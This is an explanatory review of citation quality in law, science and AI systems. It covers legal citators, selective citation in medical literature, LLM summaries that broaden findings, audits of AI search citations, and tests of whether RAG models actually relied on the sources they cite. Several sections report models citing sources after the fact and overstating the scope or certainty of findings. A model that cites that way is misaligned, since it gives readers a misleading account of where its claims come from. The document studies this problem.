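A lawyer who argues a point of Delaware law in a Delaware court has to disclose a directly adverse decision by the Delaware Supreme Court, but not one by a court in California. A checker looking for omitted decisions therefore has far fewer sources to search than in science. Whether a decision is "directly adverse" is still debatable, because the lawyer may think it depended on different facts. Finding an omitted decision also doesn't prove a violation, because lawyers only have to disclose decisions they know about.

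A brief can also cite a decision and omit how later courts treated it. In 1987, the US Supreme Court held in *Booth v. Maryland* that juries considering a death sentence could not hear evidence about the murder's effect on the victim's family. The Court overruled that holding in *Payne v. Tennessee* in 1991. The text of *Booth* did not change, so a brief that cites it for the old rule would still pass a support check.

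Overruling is the most serious treatment because courts should no longer follow the earlier decision as binding precedent. A court can also distinguish a decision by explaining why it does not apply to the case at hand, or criticize its reasoning without necessarily overruling it.

#### What citators record

Lawyers look up these treatments in commercial databases called citators, such as Shepard's, KeyCite and BCite. Legal editors read later decisions, label how each one treats the earlier case, and add signals such as colored flags. A flag applies to the case as a whole, so the lawyer still must check whether it concerns the point in the brief.

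In *Validate Your Authority*, Demir and Canbaz (2026) tested whether language models could assign these labels. Their 239 pairs, each an earlier case and a later one that discusses it, come from a 2018 study of citator errors. They sorted the labels into five groups. The last column gives the F1 score of Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model that did best on the groups.

| Group | Typical labels | Pairs | F1 |
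|---|---|---|---|
| Invalidated | Overruled, reversed | 30 | 76 |
| Criticized or questioned | Criticized, called into doubt | 49 | 65 |
| Limited or distinguished | Distinguished, not followed | 156 | 86 |
| Conflict noted | Disagreement recognized | 16 | 48 |
| Neutral | No negative treatment | 10 | 40 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash chose an acceptable group for 79.1% of the pairs, but a program that always answered "limited or distinguished" would have been right 65% of the time. With the original, finer labels, the best result was 67.7%, and always answering "distinguished" would have scored 55%.

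Gemini 2.5 Flash recognized 21 of the 30 invalidated cases. It may have given some of the other nine a different acceptable label, since 46 of the 239 pairs had more than one acceptable fine-grained label even after Demir and Canbaz excluded pairs on which experts might reasonably disagree. A commercial citator had wrongly flagged the case as negative in all ten neutral pairs.

The models received only the paragraphs in which the later decision discusses the earlier one, and a citator had already flagged every pair of decisions. The results therefore measure how well a model labels a known treatment, but not whether it can find one.

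#### Finding an overruled case

Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025), in *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, set a harder task by giving five models the full text of US Supreme Court opinions that explicitly overruled earlier decisions and asking which decisions each opinion overruled. Half of the 236 opinions were longer than about 17,600 words. Gemini 2.5 Pro named every overruled case for 73% of the opinions, and GPT-5 did so for 71%. *Payne v. Tennessee* overruled both *Booth v. Maryland* and *South Carolina v. Gathers*, but one model named *Gathers* and not *Booth*.

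The models did not necessarily do better when told which case to look for. When asked whether the opinion had overruled a particular case, GPT-5 correctly answered yes 75% of the time and answered no for 55 opinions. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered yes only 42% of the time and "unknown" for most of the rest. The correct answer was always yes, so this test does not measure false alarms. A third test asked the reverse, whether the earlier case had overruled the later one. Both models always answered correctly, but they could have done so from the dates alone.

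GPT-5 named the overruled cases for 82% of the opinions since 1954 but for only 35% of the 17 opinions from before 1882, a small sample. The models tested date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. *LegalBench* (2023) includes an easier version of the task, in which a model reads a short excerpt and decides whether it overrules an earlier decision.

#### Citations to distinguished and criticized cases

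Verma's small exploratory tests replaced a cited case with one that it distinguishes or criticizes, and models caught most of these replacements. The tests also included valid citations, where the paragraph cites the right case but that case is involved in a distinguishing or criticizing relation. GPT-4o wrongly rejected about three-quarters of these valid citations, while Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected none.

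Verma concludes that citations in the distinguished and criticized sets are especially challenging for language models, but the results support this mainly for older models. Eight of the 14 configurations rejected valid citations at a higher rate in the distinguished set than among ordinary citations in court opinions, and six rejected them at a lower rate. Only three had a higher rate in the criticized set. The sets contain at most 27 and 18 valid citations, so a single verdict changes a rate by about four to six percentage points.

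These legal tests measure whether a citation fits the paragraph. They don't check whether the cited case is still good law, a gap Verma lists among the study's limitations. None of them requires a model to find an adverse decision that a brief left out.

### Selective citation in science

*How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (Greenberg, 2009) traces the citations behind a single medical claim about inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease. The claim is that patients' muscle fibers contain abnormal amounts of beta amyloid, the protein that accumulates in the brain in Alzheimer's disease. Greenberg searched the PubMed database instead of following reference lists, so he could also find papers that nobody had cited. He found 242 papers and 675 citations.

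Of the ten papers that contained the key experimental data, four supported the claim and six weakened or refuted it. The four supportive papers received 94% of the 214 citations to these ten. Three of the neglected papers, from independent laboratories, covered 35 patients in total. They reported no affected muscle fibers in 28 patients and five or fewer in each of the others, although a typical biopsy contains thousands of fibers.

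The laboratory that produced all four supportive papers also produced two of the neglected ones, so rivalry between laboratories does not explain the pattern. Two of the four supportive papers probably reported mostly the same data, so counting papers overstates the evidence for the claim.

Greenberg's figures allow a rough calculation of coverage for 17 papers on animal and cell models of the disease. Together, these papers cited the four supportive papers 31 times and the six critical papers once. If each of the 17 could have cited all ten, average coverage was 31/68 (46%) for the supportive papers and 1/102 (1%) for the critical ones.

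An ordinary support check would catch some of the other distortions Greenberg found. For example, three papers cited an earlier study as confirming the claim, though it had found none of the protein or its precursor in three of five patients and only a few affected fibers in the other two. Other papers cited one another and came to state as fact the hypothesis that the protein accumulates before other changes appear. Nine of the 37 citations for this point led to papers that did not address the timing.

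A support check would not catch what Greenberg calls amplification, in which authors cite reviews and other papers that repeat a claim but contain no data on it. In Greenberg's study, 95% of the citation chains supporting the claim under study ran through four reviews by the same research group.

Greenberg also simulated what would happen if every supportive statement acknowledged the critical findings available at the time. Five of the six neglected papers then ranked among the network's authorities. This result follows partly from the method, because the simulation adds citations to those papers. The study covers only one claim, and deciding which papers count as critical takes judgment. A second investigator checked the extracted statements and citations for 17% of the papers.

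*Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer*, a review of surgery for cancer that has spread to the lungs, mapped the references in 51 follow-up studies of the operation. The studies cited one another heavily, but an article questioning whether the surgery works received only two citations.

#### Testing AI-written reviews

None of the audits of AI citations described earlier compares the cited sources with a list of contrary ones. A researcher could do this with a completed systematic review by labeling each included study as favorable or contrary, asking an AI tool the review's question, and calculating the share of each group that the tool cites. The tool would need access to the studies but not to the review itself, because it could otherwise copy the reference list.

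The test should also record what the tool's search returned, because the search can miss a contrary study or the answer can leave it out. If the search finds four of seven contrary trials and the answer cites one of them, contrary coverage is 4/7 × 1/4 = 1/7. Better searching could recover the three trials that the tool never found, but the tool found the other three and omitted them when writing the answer.

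### How limits disappear from a finding

A text can also leave out part of a source it cites. *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) quotes a trial of the diabetes drug dulaglutide. LLaMA 3.3 70B's summary of the trial describes the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for improving blood sugar control in youths with type 2 diabetes, but the trial's own conclusion is much narrower.

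| Detail | Trial's conclusion | AI summary |
|---|---|---|
| Dose | 0.75 or 1.5 mg once a week | Missing |
| Comparison | Better than placebo | "Effective" |
| Duration | 26 weeks | Missing |
| Population | Youths with type 2 diabetes, with or without metformin or basal insulin | Youths with type 2 diabetes |
| Other result | No effect on body-mass index | Missing |
| Safety | Not mentioned | "Safe" |

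Leaving out the other medicines hardly widens the claim, because the trial included patients with and without them. Leaving out the placebo matters more, because a reader may assume that dulaglutide did better than another treatment. Leaving out the 26-week duration also makes the benefit sound permanent. The word "safe" was added, so it needs support from elsewhere in the study.

Citations of legal findings can omit their limits in the same way. Suppose a Delaware court, ruling on a motion to dismiss, holds that a director's alleged share sales could amount to a breach of duty. A brief then cites the decision to support the rule that directors who make such sales breach their duty. The brief omits the jurisdiction and the stage of the case. On a motion to dismiss, the court assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so it has not found that anyone breached a duty.

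#### How often AI summaries broaden a finding

Peters and Chin-Yee compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts, which were 200 abstracts and 100 full medical articles. They classed a conclusion as generalized if it did any of the following:

- described a whole category of people or things without a quantity, as in "parental warmth is protective";
- reported a result in the present tense;
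- recommended an action.

The researchers compared how often 100 medical abstracts and their model-written summaries had a generalized conclusion. The summaries had one more often, by 26 to 67 percentage points for DeepSeek, 45 to 60 for ChatGPT-4o and 56 to 73 for LLaMA 3.3 70B, depending on the prompt. For Claude models, the difference was between −1 and 20 points.

Telling the models not to introduce inaccuracies made the problem worse in most cases. DeepSeek's excess rose from 26 to 67 points, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 11 to 4. Lowering the temperature, which makes a model's output less random, reduced the problem.

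For the full articles, the researchers also compared the AI summaries with expert summaries from *NEJM Journal Watch*, which is written for doctors. The AI summaries had 4.85 times the odds of containing a generalized conclusion. The researchers describe this as nearly five times more likely, but an odds ratio exaggerates the difference when the outcome is common. On the medical abstracts, for example, 89% of LLaMA 3.3's summaries had a generalized conclusion, compared with 20% of the originals, which is about 4.5 times the share but 32 times the odds.

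These percentages are not rates of unsupported claims, because Peters and Chin-Yee did not judge whether the broader conclusions were warranted. One example changes the finding that coffee "did not result in significantly more" irregular heartbeats to a statement that it "does not significantly increase" them, a change many readers would accept. The dulaglutide summary is a more serious distortion, but the measure counts both the same way. The newest models in the study date from early 2025.

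### Rating the choice of source as well as its use

In *Verified Misguidance*, the 2026 audit of ten AI models with web search, Seo and colleagues call a claim "amplified" if the source contains it but the answer presents it with materially greater certainty or scope. Of the 761,495 citations, 7.1% were amplified and another 1.1% were "contradicted", meaning that the source supported the opposite.

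The headline figure of 30.6% unfaithful citations includes neither group, because it covers only the two lowest grades. Contradicted claims are one grade higher because the source at least discusses them. Counting both groups, 38.8% of the citations fell short of full support. For a reader, a source that contradicts the answer is surely no better than one that does not address it.

The judge's instructions also allow a citation to report only one valid aspect of a source that has several, and a summary to leave out details. An answer that mentions dulaglutide's effect on blood sugar but not its lack of effect on body-mass index could therefore receive the top grade.

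#### Suitability and intent

The audit's other two grades concern the choice of source. For suitability, a language model identifies the source's subject and type, and a fixed table gives a score from 1 to 5 for that combination. For example, a medical page from a government agency scores 5, and one from a company scores 2. For intent, a second table gives a score for how well the page's purpose matches what the user wants. A tutorial scores 5 for a how-to question but 3 for a factual one. A score of 1 or 2 is a failure.

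Under these rules, 27.1% of the citations failed on suitability and 5.1% failed on intent. The intent failure rate is low largely because 73.1% of the cited pages were meant to inform, and under the table, citations to such pages never fail on intent.

Panels of specialists rated the combinations independently, and their scores closely matched the tables. But a source's type is only a rough guide to its quality. A drugmaker's official dosing information would fail because it counts as a company page, while a court opinion scores 5 even if a later court has overruled it. Both tables also rate one citation at a time, so the three favorable blood pressure trials would each pass easily.

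Seo and colleagues report that suitability failures were nearly twice as common for medical, legal and financial sources (38.3%) as for others (21.1%). Part of this gap comes from the scoring table, which gives no score below 3 for everyday topics, shopping and travel, or social and professional matters, so sources on those subjects cannot fail. Excluding those subjects raises the 21.1% to about 31%.

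#### The trade-off between faithful and suitable sources

Seo and colleagues describe a trade-off in which models that report their sources faithfully tend to choose less suitable sources. GPT-5 and Claude Haiku fit this description, but the relationship is loose. Claude Haiku was the most faithful of the ten models and ranked sixth on suitability, not last. The ten models also come from only five companies, so there are few independent cases.

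Some of the published shares also don't fit the conclusion that the three kinds of failure are independent. The researchers base that conclusion on the 0.42% of citations that failed all three tests, which is exactly the share independence would predict. But going by the other shares, about 6.6% of citations failed on both faithfulness and suitability, compared with the 8.3% expected if the two were independent. That shortfall fits a mild trade-off between them.

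Differences between companies accounted for 88% to 96% of the variation among models, depending on the grade. Seo and colleagues attribute this mainly to the companies' search systems. A comparison of two Perplexity models supports this explanation for suitability. The model with reasoning reported its sources more faithfully, with a failure rate of 18.0% compared with 34.1% for the other model, but their suitability rates differed by less than two percentage points.

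Some of the difference in faithfulness between companies may come from how the researchers extracted the claims. For OpenAI, xAI and Perplexity, the program took the two sentences before each citation marker. For Anthropic and Google, it used text that the company's software had already linked to the source. The two sentences can include one that the source was never meant to support, which would make the first three companies look worse. Giving every model the same retrieved pages and extracting the claims the same way would separate the effects of search, writing and measurement.

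## Whether the model used the source it cites

A citation can pass every support check even if the model didn't use the source. A chatbot asked for the capital of Germany can answer "Berlin" from what it learned in training, then cite a retrieved page that also names Berlin. The page supports the claim, but the chatbot would have written the same sentence without it.

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025) call this post-rationalization in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*. They define a citation as faithful if the system retrieved the document, the document supports the claim, and the document had a causal effect on the claim. Many other papers use "faithfulness" for support alone. For example, Goo and colleagues measured "citation faithfulness" by checking whether passages supported claims. Here, "reliance" means Wallat and colleagues' third condition,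 that the claim depended on the source.

### Planting words in an unrelated passage

Wallat and colleagues looked for post-rationalization in Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that the company Cohere trained to answer from retrieved documents. They gave it real users' questions with five Wikipedia passages each. The test has four steps:

1. The model answers with citations. Asked who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*, it writes "Carl Weathers" and cites passages 1 and 2.
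2. The researchers add the cited words to a passage that the model did not cite for them. In this case, they put "Carl Weathers" at the end of a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address.
3. The model answers the question again with the altered passage among its sources.
4. If the same words reappear in the answer, the researchers check whether the model now cites the altered passage for them.

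In the *Rocky* example, it cited passages 1 and 2 and the Nixon passage.

| Passage that received the words | Answers that repeated the words | Altered passage cited |
|---|---|---|
| Random, from another question | 936 | 116 (12%) |
| Relevant, but not cited before | 476 | 273 (57%) |
| Cited before for another statement | 525 | 290 (55%) |

The abstract reports that "up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness", but 57% is the share of altered passages that were cited, not the share of ordinary citations that are unfaithful. It also leaves out answers that did not repeat the words. With those included, the share is 39% (273 of the 702 relevant passages the researchers altered). *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) applies the 57% figure even more broadly, to "current attributed RAG systems", although the figure comes from one model and one set of questions.

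The test also doesn't show that the answers came from the model's training. Command R+ may have taken its answer, Carl Weathers, from passages 1 and 2, then added the bad citation to the Nixon passage because that passage contained the same words.

In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) avoided extra citations by requiring exactly one per sentence. They tested a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, by adding four words from its answer to a retrieved passage it had not cited. The citation moved to that passage in 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of cases on three Wikipedia-based datasets, but in only 2.9% on one based on other web text. In one case, adding "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon moved the citation from the article on Ledger to that summary.

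Three search agents built from the same model, with extra training that rewarded correct answers, did no better. Khan and Bhuyan warn against quoting a rate from one dataset as a property of a model. They also acknowledge that a model told to answer only from the passages may be following instructions when it cites the altered passage, since that passage does contain the words.

These experiments show that matching words can lead two different models to cite a source. They don't establish how often this happens in other models, or in ordinary use, where nobody plants the words.

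### Measuring reliance by removal

A more direct test removes a source and looks for a change in the answer. The researcher can have the model write a new answer, but its wording may change for unrelated reasons. An alternative is to keep the original answer and calculate how likely the model would be to write it without the source:

score = P(answer | all sources) − P(answer | all sources except this one)

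If the probability falls from 0.95 to 0.20 when a discography is missing, the discography's score is 0.75. This method, called leave-one-out, needs a separate calculation for every source.

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, reduce the number of calculations by removing many sources at once. Their method usually treats each sentence of the supplied text as a source and works in four steps:

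1. Keep or remove each source at random, with equal probability, and repeat this to get a set of trials.
2. For each trial, calculate the probability *p* of the original statement.
3. Convert *p* to its logit, log(*p* / (1 − *p*)), which has no upper or lower limit and is therefore easier to model as a sum.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the logit from the sources present. Each source's weight is its score.

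As an example, take the statement that George Harrison released his first solo album in November 1968 and died in November 2001. The supplied sources are a discography, an obituary and a paper on moth pheromones. Suppose the trials give these results, whether or not the moth paper is present:

| Discography | Obituary | Probability of the statement | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | Removed | 0.05 | −3 |
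| Removed | Kept | 0.27 | −1 |
| Kept | Removed | 0.73 | 1 |
| Kept | Kept | 0.95 | 3 |

With 1 for a source that is present and 0 for one that is missing, the following model fits exactly:

logit = −3 + 4 × discography + 2 × obituary + 0 × moth paper

The discography scores 4, the obituary 2 and the moth paper 0.

Real contexts contain too many sources to try every combination. Cohen-Wang and colleagues therefore use a sparse method called LASSO, which chooses the intercept *b* and weights *w* that minimize

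Σᵢ (*y*ᵢ − *b* − Σⱼ *w*ⱼ*v*ᵢⱼ)² + λ Σⱼ |*w*ⱼ|

Here *y*ᵢ is the logit in trial *i*, and *v*ᵢⱼ is 1 if source *j* was present. The second term penalizes large weights and pushes those of unimportant sources to zero. The penalty λ would also make the weights in the example slightly smaller than 4 and 2. Because a statement usually depends on only a few sources, a small number of trials is enough. For an answer about the weather in Antarctica, 32 trials identified the two sentences, out of 98, that were mainly responsible.

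ContextCite can find sources that a support check would miss. If a model misreads a sentence and writes something false, no source supports the claim, but removing sources can still identify the sentence it misread. With 32 trials, ContextCite takes about 32 times as much computation as writing the answer. It can also miss indirect reliance. If an answer says "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old", the age follows from the answer's first sentence, so ContextCite may not attribute the age to the source of the birth year.

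### When two sources carry the same fact

Removal tests can fail when sources repeat each other. Suppose two discographies both give the album's release date. The model produces the correct date with probability 0.95 if it has either discography or both, and 0.05 if it has neither. Removing one discography doesn't change that probability, so leave-one-out gives each a score of 0, although removing both lowers the probability by 0.90.

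ContextCite handles this case better but splits the credit between the two discographies. The logit is −3 with neither discography and 3 with one or both. The best linear fit without a penalty gives each a weight of 3, whereas a discography with no duplicate would get 6.

Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, measured this problem in long illustrated documents, where a chart and the text often give the same number. They tested four models on questions whose answer appeared in more than one place. For each model, they kept the 25 to 32 questions it had answered correctly. When they covered only the location listed in the benchmark, 76% to 94% of the answers were still correct. When they covered every location they had found, 20% to 53% were still correct.

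For 41% to 56% of the answers, covering one copy of the fact would have suggested that the model did not need it, but covering every copy showed that it did. In a ContextCite test with one of the models, the listed passage scored about a third as high when the fact was repeated as when it appeared only once. Covering every copy still cannot show which one the model read.

A model may already know a fact from training, and editing the supplied text doesn't remove that knowledge. Cohen-Wang and colleagues note that a supporting source can get a low score in this case. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) tested ContextCite and three other methods on models before and after extra training. For Llama 3 8B, the agreement between each method's source rankings before and after the extra training was only 0.36 to 0.43, where 1 means identical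 rankings. None of the methods could reliably separate passages the model had seen in training from new ones.

Trinh and colleagues treat low scores for supporting sources as a failure, because a user might discard useful evidence. A low score is partly right as a measure of reliance, since the model did not need the source. But the model may have ignored the source, or it may have used it and still been able to answer from its training when the source was removed.

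### Citing while writing or afterwards

A system can add citations as it writes, add them afterwards, or select passages first and write only from those. According to *Diagnosing and Repairing Citation Failures in Generative Engine Optimization* (2026), commercial systems mostly cite while writing or select passages first.

Citations added after an answer is written often cannot reflect which sources the model used. In a baseline that Yeginbergen and colleagues used, a model writes an answer, and a program with no record of what the model used then searches the documents for sentences with similar words or meaning. ContextCite also runs after the answer is complete, but it does test whether the model relied on a source.

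A model that cites while writing can rely on the source, but it may not. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) examined the internal activity of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as it answered short factual questions. They ran each question once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one, then copied parts of the model's internal activity from one run to the other. This showed which parts made the model start a citation instead of ending the sentence.

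One important signal was a name that appeared in both the document and the question, such as "Uganda" when the question asked for its capital. The model's activity at the answer, "Kampala", was not among the strongest influences. This suggests that the decision to cite is partly separate from producing the answer, at least in this small model with simple questions.

*Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compared citing sources while writing an answer with adding citations afterward. It used four datasets, and Llama-3.1-8B for nearly all the methods. The table shows the methods that add a basic document search. "Correctness" combines precision and recall against each dataset's reference citations, and "coverage" is the share of reference citations that appear in the answer.

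| Dataset | Correctness, while writing (%) | Correctness, afterwards (%) | Coverage, while writing (%) | Coverage, afterwards (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALCE | 32 | 34 | 34 | 62 |
| LongBench-Cite | 17 | 9 | 58 | 78 |
| REASONS (scientific papers) | 28 | 27 | 80 | 81 |
| FEVER (fact-checking) | 77 | 67 | 70 | 75 |

Citing afterwards had higher coverage than citing while writing on all four datasets, but higher correctness on only one. Saxena and colleagues recommend citing afterwards for high-stakes uses, partly because the gap was larger between more advanced methods. On ALCE, the advanced method that cites afterwards reached 42% correctness and 75% coverage, compared with 21% and 37% for the one that cites while writing. But these two methods also differ in how they search for and check evidence, so timing may not explain the gap.

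The coverage figures are also hard to interpret. One method has a recall of 88% on FEVER but a coverage of 27%, although the two measures have nearly the same definition.

Two human experts found full support in 78% of answers with citations added afterwards and 69% of answers with citations added during writing. They found citations that were invented or outside the reference collection in 37% and 41% of these answers, respectively. None of these results measure whether the model used the sources it cited, because a source it did not use still counts as correct if it supports the claim or matches the reference.

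### Does a reader need more than support?

A reader who wants to check a sentence may not care how the model wrote it. If the cited page gives an album's release date, the reader can confirm the date whether or not the model used that page. People also cite sources they didn't learn from. A doctor may know a fact for years before looking up a paper to cite for it, and the citation is no less useful to readers.

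This is a good argument for judging individual citations by support, but it doesn't help predict what a system will do when a source changes. Suppose two chatbots correctly report a company's refund policy and cite its website, but only one of them relies on the page. If the company changes the policy on its website, the chatbot that relies on the page will give the new policy, while the other may repeat the old one and cite the page that now contradicts it.

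*Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026) tested this situation with facts that had changed after the models' training, such as which club a footballer plays for. When the models gave an outdated answer to an open question that asked for a source, the cited page contradicted the answer in 27 of 33 cases. When they gave the current answer, the cited page contradicted it in 6 of 694 cases.

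A support check would catch those 27 errors, which strengthens the case for using support to test finished answers. But the same answers could have passed the check before the facts changed. A high support score on familiar facts is therefore weak evidence that a system will get new facts right.

Giving a model the right page can make it rely on that page more. In a test on sports claims, gemma-4-31b accepted 14 of 50 outdated claims when it had to find the relevant page in search results. It didn't open a page in any of those 14 cases. It accepted none when the researchers put the page in its prompt. The smaller qwen3-8b accepted 8 of 49 outdated claims with the page in its prompt, compared with 16 when it had to search.

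More reliance on sources is not always better, because a system that follows its sources will also repeat their mistakes. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which GPT-5.2 had to answer from its training. Its accuracy fell from 89.2% to 33.7% when the supplied text plausibly contradicted what it had learned. *Task Matters* (2025) also found the opposite problem, in which models drew on their training when the task required them to use only the supplied text. How closely a system should follow its sources depends on the use. A tool that summarizes a contract should report an unusual clause as written, while one that answers medical questions should not repeat an obvious misprint in a dose.

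Someone choosing a system for documents that change often can test it by altering a fact, such as a price or a deadline, in every supplied copy and asking about it again. If the answer gives the new value, the system used the supplied text, because it could not have learned that value in training. Giving each copy a different value may also show which one it used, although the conflict could affect the answer. The new values should be plausible, because a model may reject an absurd price even if it would accept a realistic one.
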